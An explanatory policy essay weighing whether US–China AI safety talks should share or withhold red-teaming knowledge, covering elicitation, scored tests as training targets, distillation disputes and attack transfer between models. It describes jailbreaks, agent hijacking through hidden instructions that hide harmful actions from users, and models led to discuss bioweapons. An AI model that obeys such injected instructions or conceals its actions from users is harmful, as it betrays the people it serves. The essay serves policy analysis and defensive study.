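# Should AI safety cooperation between rival states withhold specific attack tactics?

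## What is being proposed, and what are the two governments discussing?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold government talks on the risks and benefits of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United States calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China calls them the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. American officials expect the talks to cover how each country tests its most capable models before release. In much of this testing, developers attack their own models to find faults. A written account of a successful attack helps the model's owner fix the fault, but it can also teach a rival how to build or test a stronger system, and anyone who has it can try the attack on other models with the same weakness. Two states that compete over AI but both want it to be safe therefore have to decide how much of their testing knowledge to share.

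### The Carnegie proposal

The clearest proposal so far is in Singer (2026), *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a short commentary from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. Singer wrote it the day before President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. He recommended that the two governments discuss how best to structure red teams, the groups who deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix it. In his view, the governments should not explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology, where the same facts can be used for medicine and weapons.

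Singer argued for talks because a model from either country can be misused to do damage in the other. American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had already found software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to catch up soon. Testing is a sensible place to start because neither country does it well yet. Singer compared it to crash-testing cars, but conceded that AI tests are immature and mostly non-standard, and that models keep changing after release as developers update them and users discover new abilities. He also thought China had become a better partner than it was two years earlier. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institution, had developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, had said that the lab's results resembled his company's.

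Singer gives much less argument for the limits. He justifies the biology restriction in half a sentence, saying the knowledge could increase risks, and gives no separate reason for the restriction on prompting. As a safeguard, he says the US government should work closely with the companies that build frontier models, so that officials do not accidentally give away intellectual property or national-security information. The companies know best which of their methods are sensitive, but they also have commercial reasons to call a great deal sensitive. Singer tells officials to bear those interests in mind but does not say who should decide when a company and the government disagree.

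A longer version of the argument had appeared five weeks earlier in the journal Foreign Affairs. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) give the reason missing from the shorter version: specific tactics, if revealed, "could enhance a rival's own AI development". Their rule is to share how one looks for risks but withhold the specifics of what one finds. They apply it to red-teaming, to the outer defences around a model, and to laboratory studies that measure whether people do bench work faster or more accurately with a model's help than with published literature alone.

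| Work | What the two sides may discuss | What each side should keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | How to set up experiments; how to cover more threats, for instance with language models in place of human experts; how to probe models inside coding or browsing applications | The exact methods that make a model misbehave; strategies that lead it to reveal sensitive data |
| Laboratory studies | Laboratory security; harmless experiments that can stand in for dangerous ones | How experts draw help out of the model; the precise biological or chemical knowledge that would make its help unsafe |
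| Safeguards | Content filters, limits on what a model may execute, restrictions on use | Approaches that require access to a model's inner workings |

The rule is hard to apply. A method that reliably makes a model fail is both a way of looking for faults and a finding about that model, so it belongs in both columns. Using one language model to attack another is listed as a topic in the middle column, but a detailed enough description of it would be a working attack tool. Knight and Singer do not say how much detail is too much. They point instead to the Cold War, when American scientists told the Soviet Union about coded locks, known as permissive action links, that prevent unauthorised nuclear use. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the same precedent. It cautions that AI safety techniques are often dual-use, meaning that they serve harm or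 capability as well as protection.

### What testers do

To illustrate the vocabulary with a harmless example, suppose a company sells schools a tutoring chatbot that should help pupils with their essays but refuse to write them.

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a system, with its owner's consent, to find its faults before others do. For example, the company might pay a few teachers to spend a week trying to get a finished essay out of the chatbot. If one of them succeeds by disguising the request as a scene in a play, that request is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from giving dangerous or, as in this example, merely unwanted help.

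An evaluation is a structured, scored test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a hundred geometry problems with a marking scheme. Elicitation means using techniques such as careful prompting, tools, added software and further training to get the model's best performance on the test. If a chatbot solves more of the problems when it has a drawing tool and instructions to show its working, then testing it with the questions alone understated its ability.

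Elicitation and jailbreaking overlap in practice, because a tester who wants to know the worst a model can do often has to get past its refusals first. But a rival could use them differently. A jailbreak exposes a weakness in a model's defences, whereas a good elicitation technique makes a model perform better and may also work on the rival's own model.

An attack tactic is a way of making a particular system fail, described in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. "Pupils can get round the refusal by presenting the essay as fiction" describes a class of attack, while the teacher's exact wording, together with the version of the chatbot on which it worked, is a tactic. The company could go beyond describing the class and tell a competitor how often such requests succeed, in which school subjects they succeed most and how many attempts they take, without sharing the wording.

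Figures of this intermediate sort already circulate between the two countries. Knight and Singer cite US government research on R1-0528, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that anyone can download and modify. Standard jailbreaking methods drew harmful responses from it 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American systems. R1-0528 is now an old model, and the research comes from one of the two rivals, so the numbers are weak evidence about Chinese models in late 2026. But the research does show that a government can publish a damaging result about a rival's model, including the success rate, without publishing the prompts.

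### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly, largely because of who attended. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team and brought technical experts, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). China sent political and foreign-policy officials who, according to Singer, mainly wanted export controls lifted. Accounts also differ on what the talks were about. MacCarthy and Schonander say they focused on military applications, while Singer says the Americans came to discuss the most extreme risks AI could cause.

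In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden took a narrower step, affirming the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this their first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI. The statement required neither side to reveal anything. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each government had its own reasons for the policy, and that the two negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement.

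Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 reopened the official track. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices for keeping advanced models away from non-state actors, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. The first meeting had not yet taken place when MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in mid-July. In the meantime, Washington had used an export order to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's newest models. No Chinese institution was in the company's programme that lets outside organisations use Mythos to strengthen their own software.

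The two governments held their first dialogue on AI during their eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement of 24 September carried in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi was in the United States on a state visit that week, and at the end of the visit the governments announced the dialogue in its present form, together with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they would exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits and hold the next round in November. The White House fact sheet, as reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), closely matches this account but uses the name "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Neither Xinhua nor Berkowitz mentions testing.

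The incident channel was equally vague. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The most specific official statement on testing comes from Bessent's speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said that Washington expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to his prepared remarks as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was only Washington's expectation, and he did not describe any practice that either side would disclose.

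Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) translated Bessent's "best practices" as 测试规范, which means testing norms or specifications. This may just be a reporter's shorthand, but the two phrases would commit the governments to different things. They could agree on testing norms without describing how either of them tests, whereas exchanging practices would require some description of their methods. Chinese state media, including China Daily in *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), welcomed the prospect of talks but complained about American export limits.

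Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough and notes that no American account had yet appeared. The only concrete result on AI came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement does not concern testing before release, and according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in the same interview Bessent called American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against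 "dangerous" Chinese models, which suggests he was not about to share methods.

It is unclear whether the round due in November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, gave the date as 27 November and said that preparations were under way within the trade consultations, but it is the only source for this. Three days before that date, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still gave only the month.

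By early December, neither government was known to have announced that the round had taken place. Silence proves little in diplomacy, but the Chinese Commerce Ministry was quick to publicise other talks with Washington that month. It announced a meeting on farm trade the day after it ended (Anews, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026), so it would have been odd not to mention a completed AI round. Postponement therefore looks somewhat more likely than a secret meeting, though the evidence does not settle the question. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

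### A dispute over detail

The American analysts who favour these talks agree that red-teaming belongs on the agenda but disagree, sometimes apparently without noticing, about how much to say about it. MacCarthy and Schonander endorse the agenda that Knight and Singer set out, but then write that each side should feel free to share the "approaches and tools" it has developed. These include testing protocols, red-teaming, techniques for keeping models within safe environments, and alignment, the work of making a model do what its users intend. A tool is much more specific than an approach, so if Washington gave Beijing a program that runs red-team attacks automatically, it would also be sharing the tactics. Alignment often involves changing the model itself, and Knight and Singer rule out any discussion that requires access to a model's inner workings.

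MacCarthy and Schonander set no limit on detail and let the participants decide how much to share. They might well accept a limit if someone pointed out the conflict, since they want a modest exchange among specialists, without bargaining.

Dividing topics into safety and capability does not remove the difficulty. Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), says that in some areas working out how to test for a capability is very close to working out how to build it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that both the risks and the benefits of cooperation depend on the specific area. Even within a single area, the content of an exchange can vary widely, as the tutoring example shows. Bessent's phrase "best practices" would cover a general account of how to recruit and organise a red team,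 a full testing protocol with success rates and, on a generous reading, the prompts that worked.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that whether the incident channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. An exchange about testing would raise the same problem more often, because it would involve such information even when nothing had gone wrong.

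The dispute is over how detailed a description of an attack can be before it stops helping both countries protect their models and starts helping one of them overtake or attack the other. Neither government has said publicly where it would set that limit.

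## How can red-teaming knowledge help a rival build stronger systems?

When a state explains how it tests its models, a rival may learn to build better models or to attack that state's models. In the tutoring example, a competitor that learns the teacher's exact wording can get finished essays out of the company's chatbot, but this doesn't make the competitor's own chatbot any better at geometry. Learning that a drawing tool raises geometry scores lets the competitor add one to its own product, but doesn't help it get around the company's safeguards.

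Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. Two concern better models. Joint work could raise the capability of the best models everywhere, which a state will dislike if it had hoped to be the only one to benefit, or it could help the rival more than it helps the leader. The other two concern exposure to attack. A state might reveal secrets about another strategic technology, such as weak points in its computer networks, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by planting a hidden backdoor in shared software.

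### Getting more out of the same model

Knowledge of elicitation is what most directly helps a rival build better models, because a technique that improves a model's performance in a test will often improve it in ordinary use.

Bucknall and colleagues give the example of instructing a model to "think step by step". A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that writes out its intermediate steps can build on them before answering. The instruction significantly improved performance on many tasks and became a valuable technique for testers. Developers have since written it into the standing instructions of some of their reasoning models. It is four words long and requires no retraining, so a rival that learned of it could adopt it immediately.

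A September 2026 result shows how much elicitation can affect a current model's score. ARC Prize, a foundation that sets reasoning tests for AI, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. The model was run with two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the other. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes for itself as it plays. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

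Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is about as wide when the setting is the same. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the second one. At the lowest setting, it scored 35.2 and 96.7 per cent. The harness therefore mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The second harness also cost less at every setting, and on the games Astra solved with both, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) with the second. A developer short of advanced chips would value that saving.

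ARC-AGI-3 probably exaggerates the usual benefit. Its games last many turns, so a model that loses track of its earlier reasoning is set back repeatedly, and a harness like this would help much less on a test made up of single questions. OpenAI had already published the method in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game once OpenAI's own harness retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations. No leading model had got past the first level on the public leaderboard for that game. The two results are good evidence that elicitation can raise performance a great deal, but no government could have kept this technique from a rival, because it was already public.

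### Scored tests as training targets

A rival can also use an evaluation to train its models if a computer can score the results. It would use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

Suppose that a program can mark the tutoring chatbot's geometry answers. The developer has the model attempt the same problem eight times, and the program gives each attempt a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. In one common version of the method, the training software then subtracts the average from each score:

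advantage of an attempt = its score − the average score of the group

Each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive number more likely and those with a negative number less likely. Over thousands of problems, the model's average score rises. The developer never has to show the model how to solve a problem and needs only a supply of problems and a reliable way to mark the answers, both of which a good automated evaluation contains.

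The same procedure works for dangerous skills. In his commentary for RAND, Karson Elmgren points out that a developer could use an evaluation of a model's ability to help with offensive cyber operations to train that ability into a model. Bucknall and colleagues write that a numerical test of a dangerous capability can serve as a "guiding measure" for anyone trying to build a system that has it. Even without training on the test, a developer could try several designs and keep whichever scores best.

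For training a rival's models, a program that sets and marks new problems in large numbers is much more valuable than a list of questions, because a model can memorise the answers to a hundred fixed questions without getting better at the subject. A test far beyond the models' ability would also give them little to train on unless it awarded partial marks. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

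Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) provides some evidence that rivals want such material. In February, the company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of its Claude models and train their own models on them. It said that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which is the job of the marking program in the geometry example. It also said that one purpose of such campaigns was to generate tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning. If the accusation is right, developers will go to some trouble to obtain both the tasks and the marking.

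However, the evidence is thin. Anthropic describes it in a post but does not include the underlying records, and the company competes with these companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic attributes about 150,000 of the more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, roughly 1 per cent, and grading was only one of the things DeepSeek asked Claude to do.

Bucknall and colleagues note that developers tend to compete to do well on demanding evaluations, which could be useful if the evaluation measures safety. A rival that received an automated red-teaming system that scores whether models refuse dangerous requests could use it to train its own models to refuse more reliably. But the rival could also reverse the scoring, so that a second model earns a point each time its attack succeeds. Training on that score would teach the second model to write better attacks, which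 the rival could then use against your models.

### Answers inside the test

To test whether a chatbot can help someone work with a dangerous pathogen, an expert must write questions that separate useful answers from plausible nonsense, and a marking scheme that describes what a useful answer would contain. Anyone who receives the complete test receives some of that expertise, whether or not they own a model.

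Bucknall and colleagues treat this as a serious obstacle to sharing evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities. A state's study of how much damage an AI system could do to its digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. Sharing the study could reveal this knowledge to a rival, which could use it to plan an attack without any AI.

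A rival with its own weapons laboratories would probably learn less from a biology test than a small group without trained scientists would, so part of the danger is that the test spreads further than the two governments intend. Tests on other subjects avoid this problem, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could cooperate on measuring false or biased content. They also cite early demonstrations of secure computing environments where developers can run an evaluation while its questions stay private. If these work at scale, one side could learn how its model performed without receiving the test.

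### Jailbreaks and the distillation dispute

Until the developer fixes the vulnerability, a rival with a working jailbreak can use the model for harmful work, including cyber operations against the developer's own country. But the jailbreak usually contains little that would help anyone build a model.

American officials argue that jailbreaks also help rivals build models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo on what he called industrial-scale distillation by foreign entities based mainly in China. He wrote that they had used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and "jailbreaking techniques to expose proprietary information", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged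 in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

The memo named no companies, according to Defense One (2026), but OpenAI had already told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models by "new, obfuscated methods". Lawfare reports that Google also described an attack that month, involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

Anthropic gave the most detailed of these accounts and did not mention jailbreaks in it. It says the Chinese developers bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Many of the prompts would have looked harmless on their own. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because the requests were numerous, repetitive and concentrated on abilities such as coding and using software tools.

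Some of the prompts resemble elicitation. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would have produced large amounts of training material. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Written reasoning is more useful for training than an answer alone because it gives the second model a method to imitate. Such reasoning may be the kind of proprietary information Kratsios had in mind, though Anthropic does not say the Chinese developers had to defeat a safeguard to get it.

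The accusations became more formal on 8 September, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. The agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai and said the activity had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*. They also called distillation "the core" of Chinese companies' AI development strategy, CyberScoop reports.

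China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the next day as groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies use worldwide, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai had earlier called the American campaign a new round of technology controls.

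The ministry did not deny that Chinese companies distil American models. The disagreement is mainly about the scale of the practice, whether it involves deception, and whether it amounts to theft. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). In one openly published project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, but distillation is not in itself illegal.

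When American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official cited by Reuters. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

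How much distillation has helped is also in dispute. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) offers some support for the American view. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to one person familiar with the matter. But three days before the report, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and claimed that a new design let it match models about three or four times its size. If the claim is true, engineering can make up for some of the loss when a developer cannot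 distil.

Distillation is better suited to catching up with a leading model than to overtaking it. It can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but cannot reproduce everything the leading model does. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying on distillation too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time. Even so, a rival that keeps catching up is still a problem for a state that values its lead.

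### Repairs that make a system more useful

Developers have to repair the faults that red-teamers find, and knowledge of how to repair models has other uses. Elmgren's first example in the RAND commentary is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the model produce more of what they rate highly. Developers use it to make models decline harmful requests, but it works just as well for other preferences, including the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety technique that also improves performance.

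A less obvious case is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers pursue it largely to find out whether a system is safe enough to use. Elmgren says its discoveries have inspired more efficient AI designs in a few cases. The resulting systems were no safer than others, but they needed less computing power, which helps developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips.

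Even a repair with no such side effects could lead a rival to use AI more boldly. Elmgren compares safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. Armed forces are more likely to adopt a model once it is reliable and easy to control. He warns that China could become a stronger competitor, that a somewhat safer but still unreliable system could start a military crisis, or that a large accident could spread beyond China's borders. Similarly, American officials once worried that better controls would lead Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness.

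Elmgren offers no case in which shared AI safety knowledge led a military to field a system earlier, so for AI this remains a prediction. The argument also applies as much to a general description of a fault as to a working attack, if the description leads to a good repair. A government that treated the argument as decisive would therefore have to refuse almost any help that made a rival's models more dependable, not just withhold attack tactics.

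### How large are these risks?

Bucknall and colleagues judged how serious their four risks would be in four areas of technical work. The first is verification, which means checking claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used in training. The others are protocols (written procedures and best practices), infrastructure (shared software and computers), and evaluations, which include red-teaming.

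| Area | Raises capability everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

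Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on. Verification can often be limited to claims that both sides already know about, and protocols mostly record existing knowledge. Evaluations are harder because they come with elicitation techniques, which could improve a rival's models, and because tests in sensitive fields contain specialist knowledge. Joint testing might also give the rival access to a model, though they think it unlikely that misuse would go completely undetected. They do not recommend avoiding evaluations altogether.

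No rating in the table is higher than moderate. The rating for general capability rests on the view that elicitation contributes little compared with what developers achieve when they set out to improve their models. The ARC-AGI-3 result, in which a change of harness raised a model's score from well below perfect to almost perfect, does not show that this rating is too low. OpenAI, which made the model, had already found the relevant settings itself and had a strong commercial reason to look for them. A capable rival has the same incentive, although delaying it by even a few months could matter if progress is fast.

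The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement rather than measurements, and each covers a very mixed area. Evaluations range from tests of political bias to tests of help with biological weapons, and red-teaming has no rating of its own. Infrastructure is rated at least as high as evaluations in every column, largely because it includes shared computers that a partner could misuse or tamper with. Yet Bucknall and colleagues regard common software for running evaluations, such as Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute, as relatively safe. They think the same of work on testing the monitoring systems around a model.

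The ARC-AGI-3 harnesses make it hard to separate infrastructure from elicitation. Both harnesses are software for running a test, but one also got far better performance from the model. Software that only delivers questions and records answers would carry little risk. If it also manages a model's memory or tools, a rival could copy it to improve a product.

### What a rule about attack tactics would miss

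Most of this evidence suggests that a rival learns little about building a model from a jailbreak for another one, but can learn a good deal from elicitation tools and scored tests. Testers used the prompt "Think step by step" before developers built it into their products. The same model scored very differently with the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to grade them, and if Anthropic is right, Chinese developers used Claude to supply both.

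Some attack tactics can also help a rival develop its own models. If a prompt makes a model reveal reasoning that its developer meant to hide, a rival can collect that reasoning as training data. The reported delay at Z.AI suggests that a method for evading the systems that detect distillation would be even more useful. Governments would have reason to withhold both tactics even if they cared only about keeping their lead. An ordinary jailbreak that produces one forbidden answer would not help a rival's development in the same way.

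Elicitation tools and scored tests also vary in how much they help a rival. A technique that a company has already published gives a rival nothing new, and a short list of questions is poor training material. The greatest risk comes from unpublished software that improves performance on many tasks, and from automatic scorers that come with a large supply of problems in a sensitive field.

The rule that Knight and Singer proposed would restrict some of this, since it covers elicitation by experts in laboratory studies as well as attack methods. But it would allow discussion of how to probe models inside coding or browsing applications, and of how to use language models in place of human experts. If detailed enough, discussion of probing could include a harness that makes a rival's coding model better, and discussion of replacing experts could include an automatic grader that the rival could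 use in training. An official could remove every working jailbreak from such an exchange and still give the rival the harness and the grader.

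## What safety is lost when specific attacks are withheld?

Under Knight and Singer's proposed rule, the two governments would describe how they look for faults but withhold the inputs that expose them. This makes the faults harder to repair. Suppose a competitor tells the tutoring company that pupils can get finished essays by presenting the request as fiction. The company's engineers try a few such requests, and the chatbot refuses them all. They can't tell whether the warning was wrong, out of date, or about wording they haven't thought of. With the teacher's exact wording, they could reproduce the failure and find out which safeguard let the request through.

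They would need the wording again after the repair. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that worked once may fail the next time even if nothing has changed. If an attack works with probability p, the chance that it fails n times in a row on an unrepaired model is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Engineers can't test whether an attack works on their system if they have only a general warning about it. With the specific attack, they can run it repeatedly. An attack that works half the time would fail five times in a row by luck only about 3 per cent of the time, so five runs are a reasonable check. If it works one time in twenty, the engineers need nearly 70 runs for the same confidence.

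In a recent case, a developer asked for this kind of detail. In July 2026, Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, got two of Moonshot's Kimi models to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. It emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again about a week later, and in September it published an account that left out the key details. According to Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekada 'güvenlik skandalı'*, a Turkish report relaying the BBC's coverage, Moonshot replied only after the BBC asked it for comment. It then asked Mindgard for more detail and said that its own evaluations generally showed a high refusal rate for such requests. If that is true, Moonshot's tests had missed the fault and a general warning would not have helped much. But Moonshot took weeks to ask, and Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* notes that Mindgard did not establish whether the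 models' advice would have worked.

### Attacks that work on several models

An American developer can help a Chinese one by sharing specific attacks, because an attack found on one model can also work on others. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues showed that attacks computed on open-weight models could also work on other companies' commercial models. Those models are now obsolete, but more recent evidence supports the same conclusion.

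*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to hijack AI agents, which are models that act through software, for instance by reading email or editing code. In a hijacking attack, also called indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. An attack counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, left no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The American models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon and Meta, and the Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

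Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. Participants eventually beat Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus in 13 of them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a study of an earlier competition, reports attack success rates near 100 per cent across a range of models.

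The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others to see whether they transferred. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL failed against 53 per cent of them, Amazon's Nova 1 Premier against 51 per cent, and Opus 4.5 against 2.5 per cent. Kimi K2 failed against 30 per cent when it reasoned before answering and 35 per cent when it did not. How often an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had first succeeded against.

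| Model the attack originally beat | How often it worked on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 to 81 per cent, depending on the model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 to 69 per cent |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1 to 5 per cent on Opus 4.5; over 10 per cent on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL | 0 per cent on Opus 4.5, 1 per cent on Sonnet 4.5; 25 to 64 per cent on more vulnerable models |

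Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on well-defended models exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks work on vulnerable models. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The rerun included only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are. They saw the whole conversation before writing their attacks, which a real attacker usually can't do. The competition has run several more times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but the models tested here date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

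If the pattern still holds, the American attacks that would help Chinese developers most are the most dangerous to share. An attack that beats the best-defended American model would probably expose a fault in a Chinese one, but the recipient could use it against the American model until someone repaired that too. Attacks that work only on weaker models are much less risky to share. The researchers published 95 that had beaten Qwen but did not work on any closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps its parameters private. Withholding attacks like these as part of a ban on sharing any attacks would lose the repairs they make possible and protect very little.

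The pattern also makes a fair exchange difficult. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants any cooperation, including on red-teaming and evaluation methods, to be reciprocal, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. If the two sides swapped equal numbers of attacks on their own models, the United States would probably give away more than it received.

### How exposed are Chinese models?

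The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the best-known comparison in September 2025. The agency now calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The comparison covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones, and is the source of the 94 per cent jailbreak rate for R1-0528 mentioned earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* adds that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

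NIST's summary does not give the number of requests or attacks behind these figures. A ratio of 12 can also describe very different levels of danger, such as 12 per cent against 1 or 60 against 5. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives one absolute figure: V3.1, another DeepSeek model, produced phishing emails in 48 per cent of hijacking attempts in one set of tests.

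The comparison was also political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that it showed "American AI dominates", and the centre counted how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. A Chinese official would have reason to doubt that the testers were neutral, even if the security results are right.

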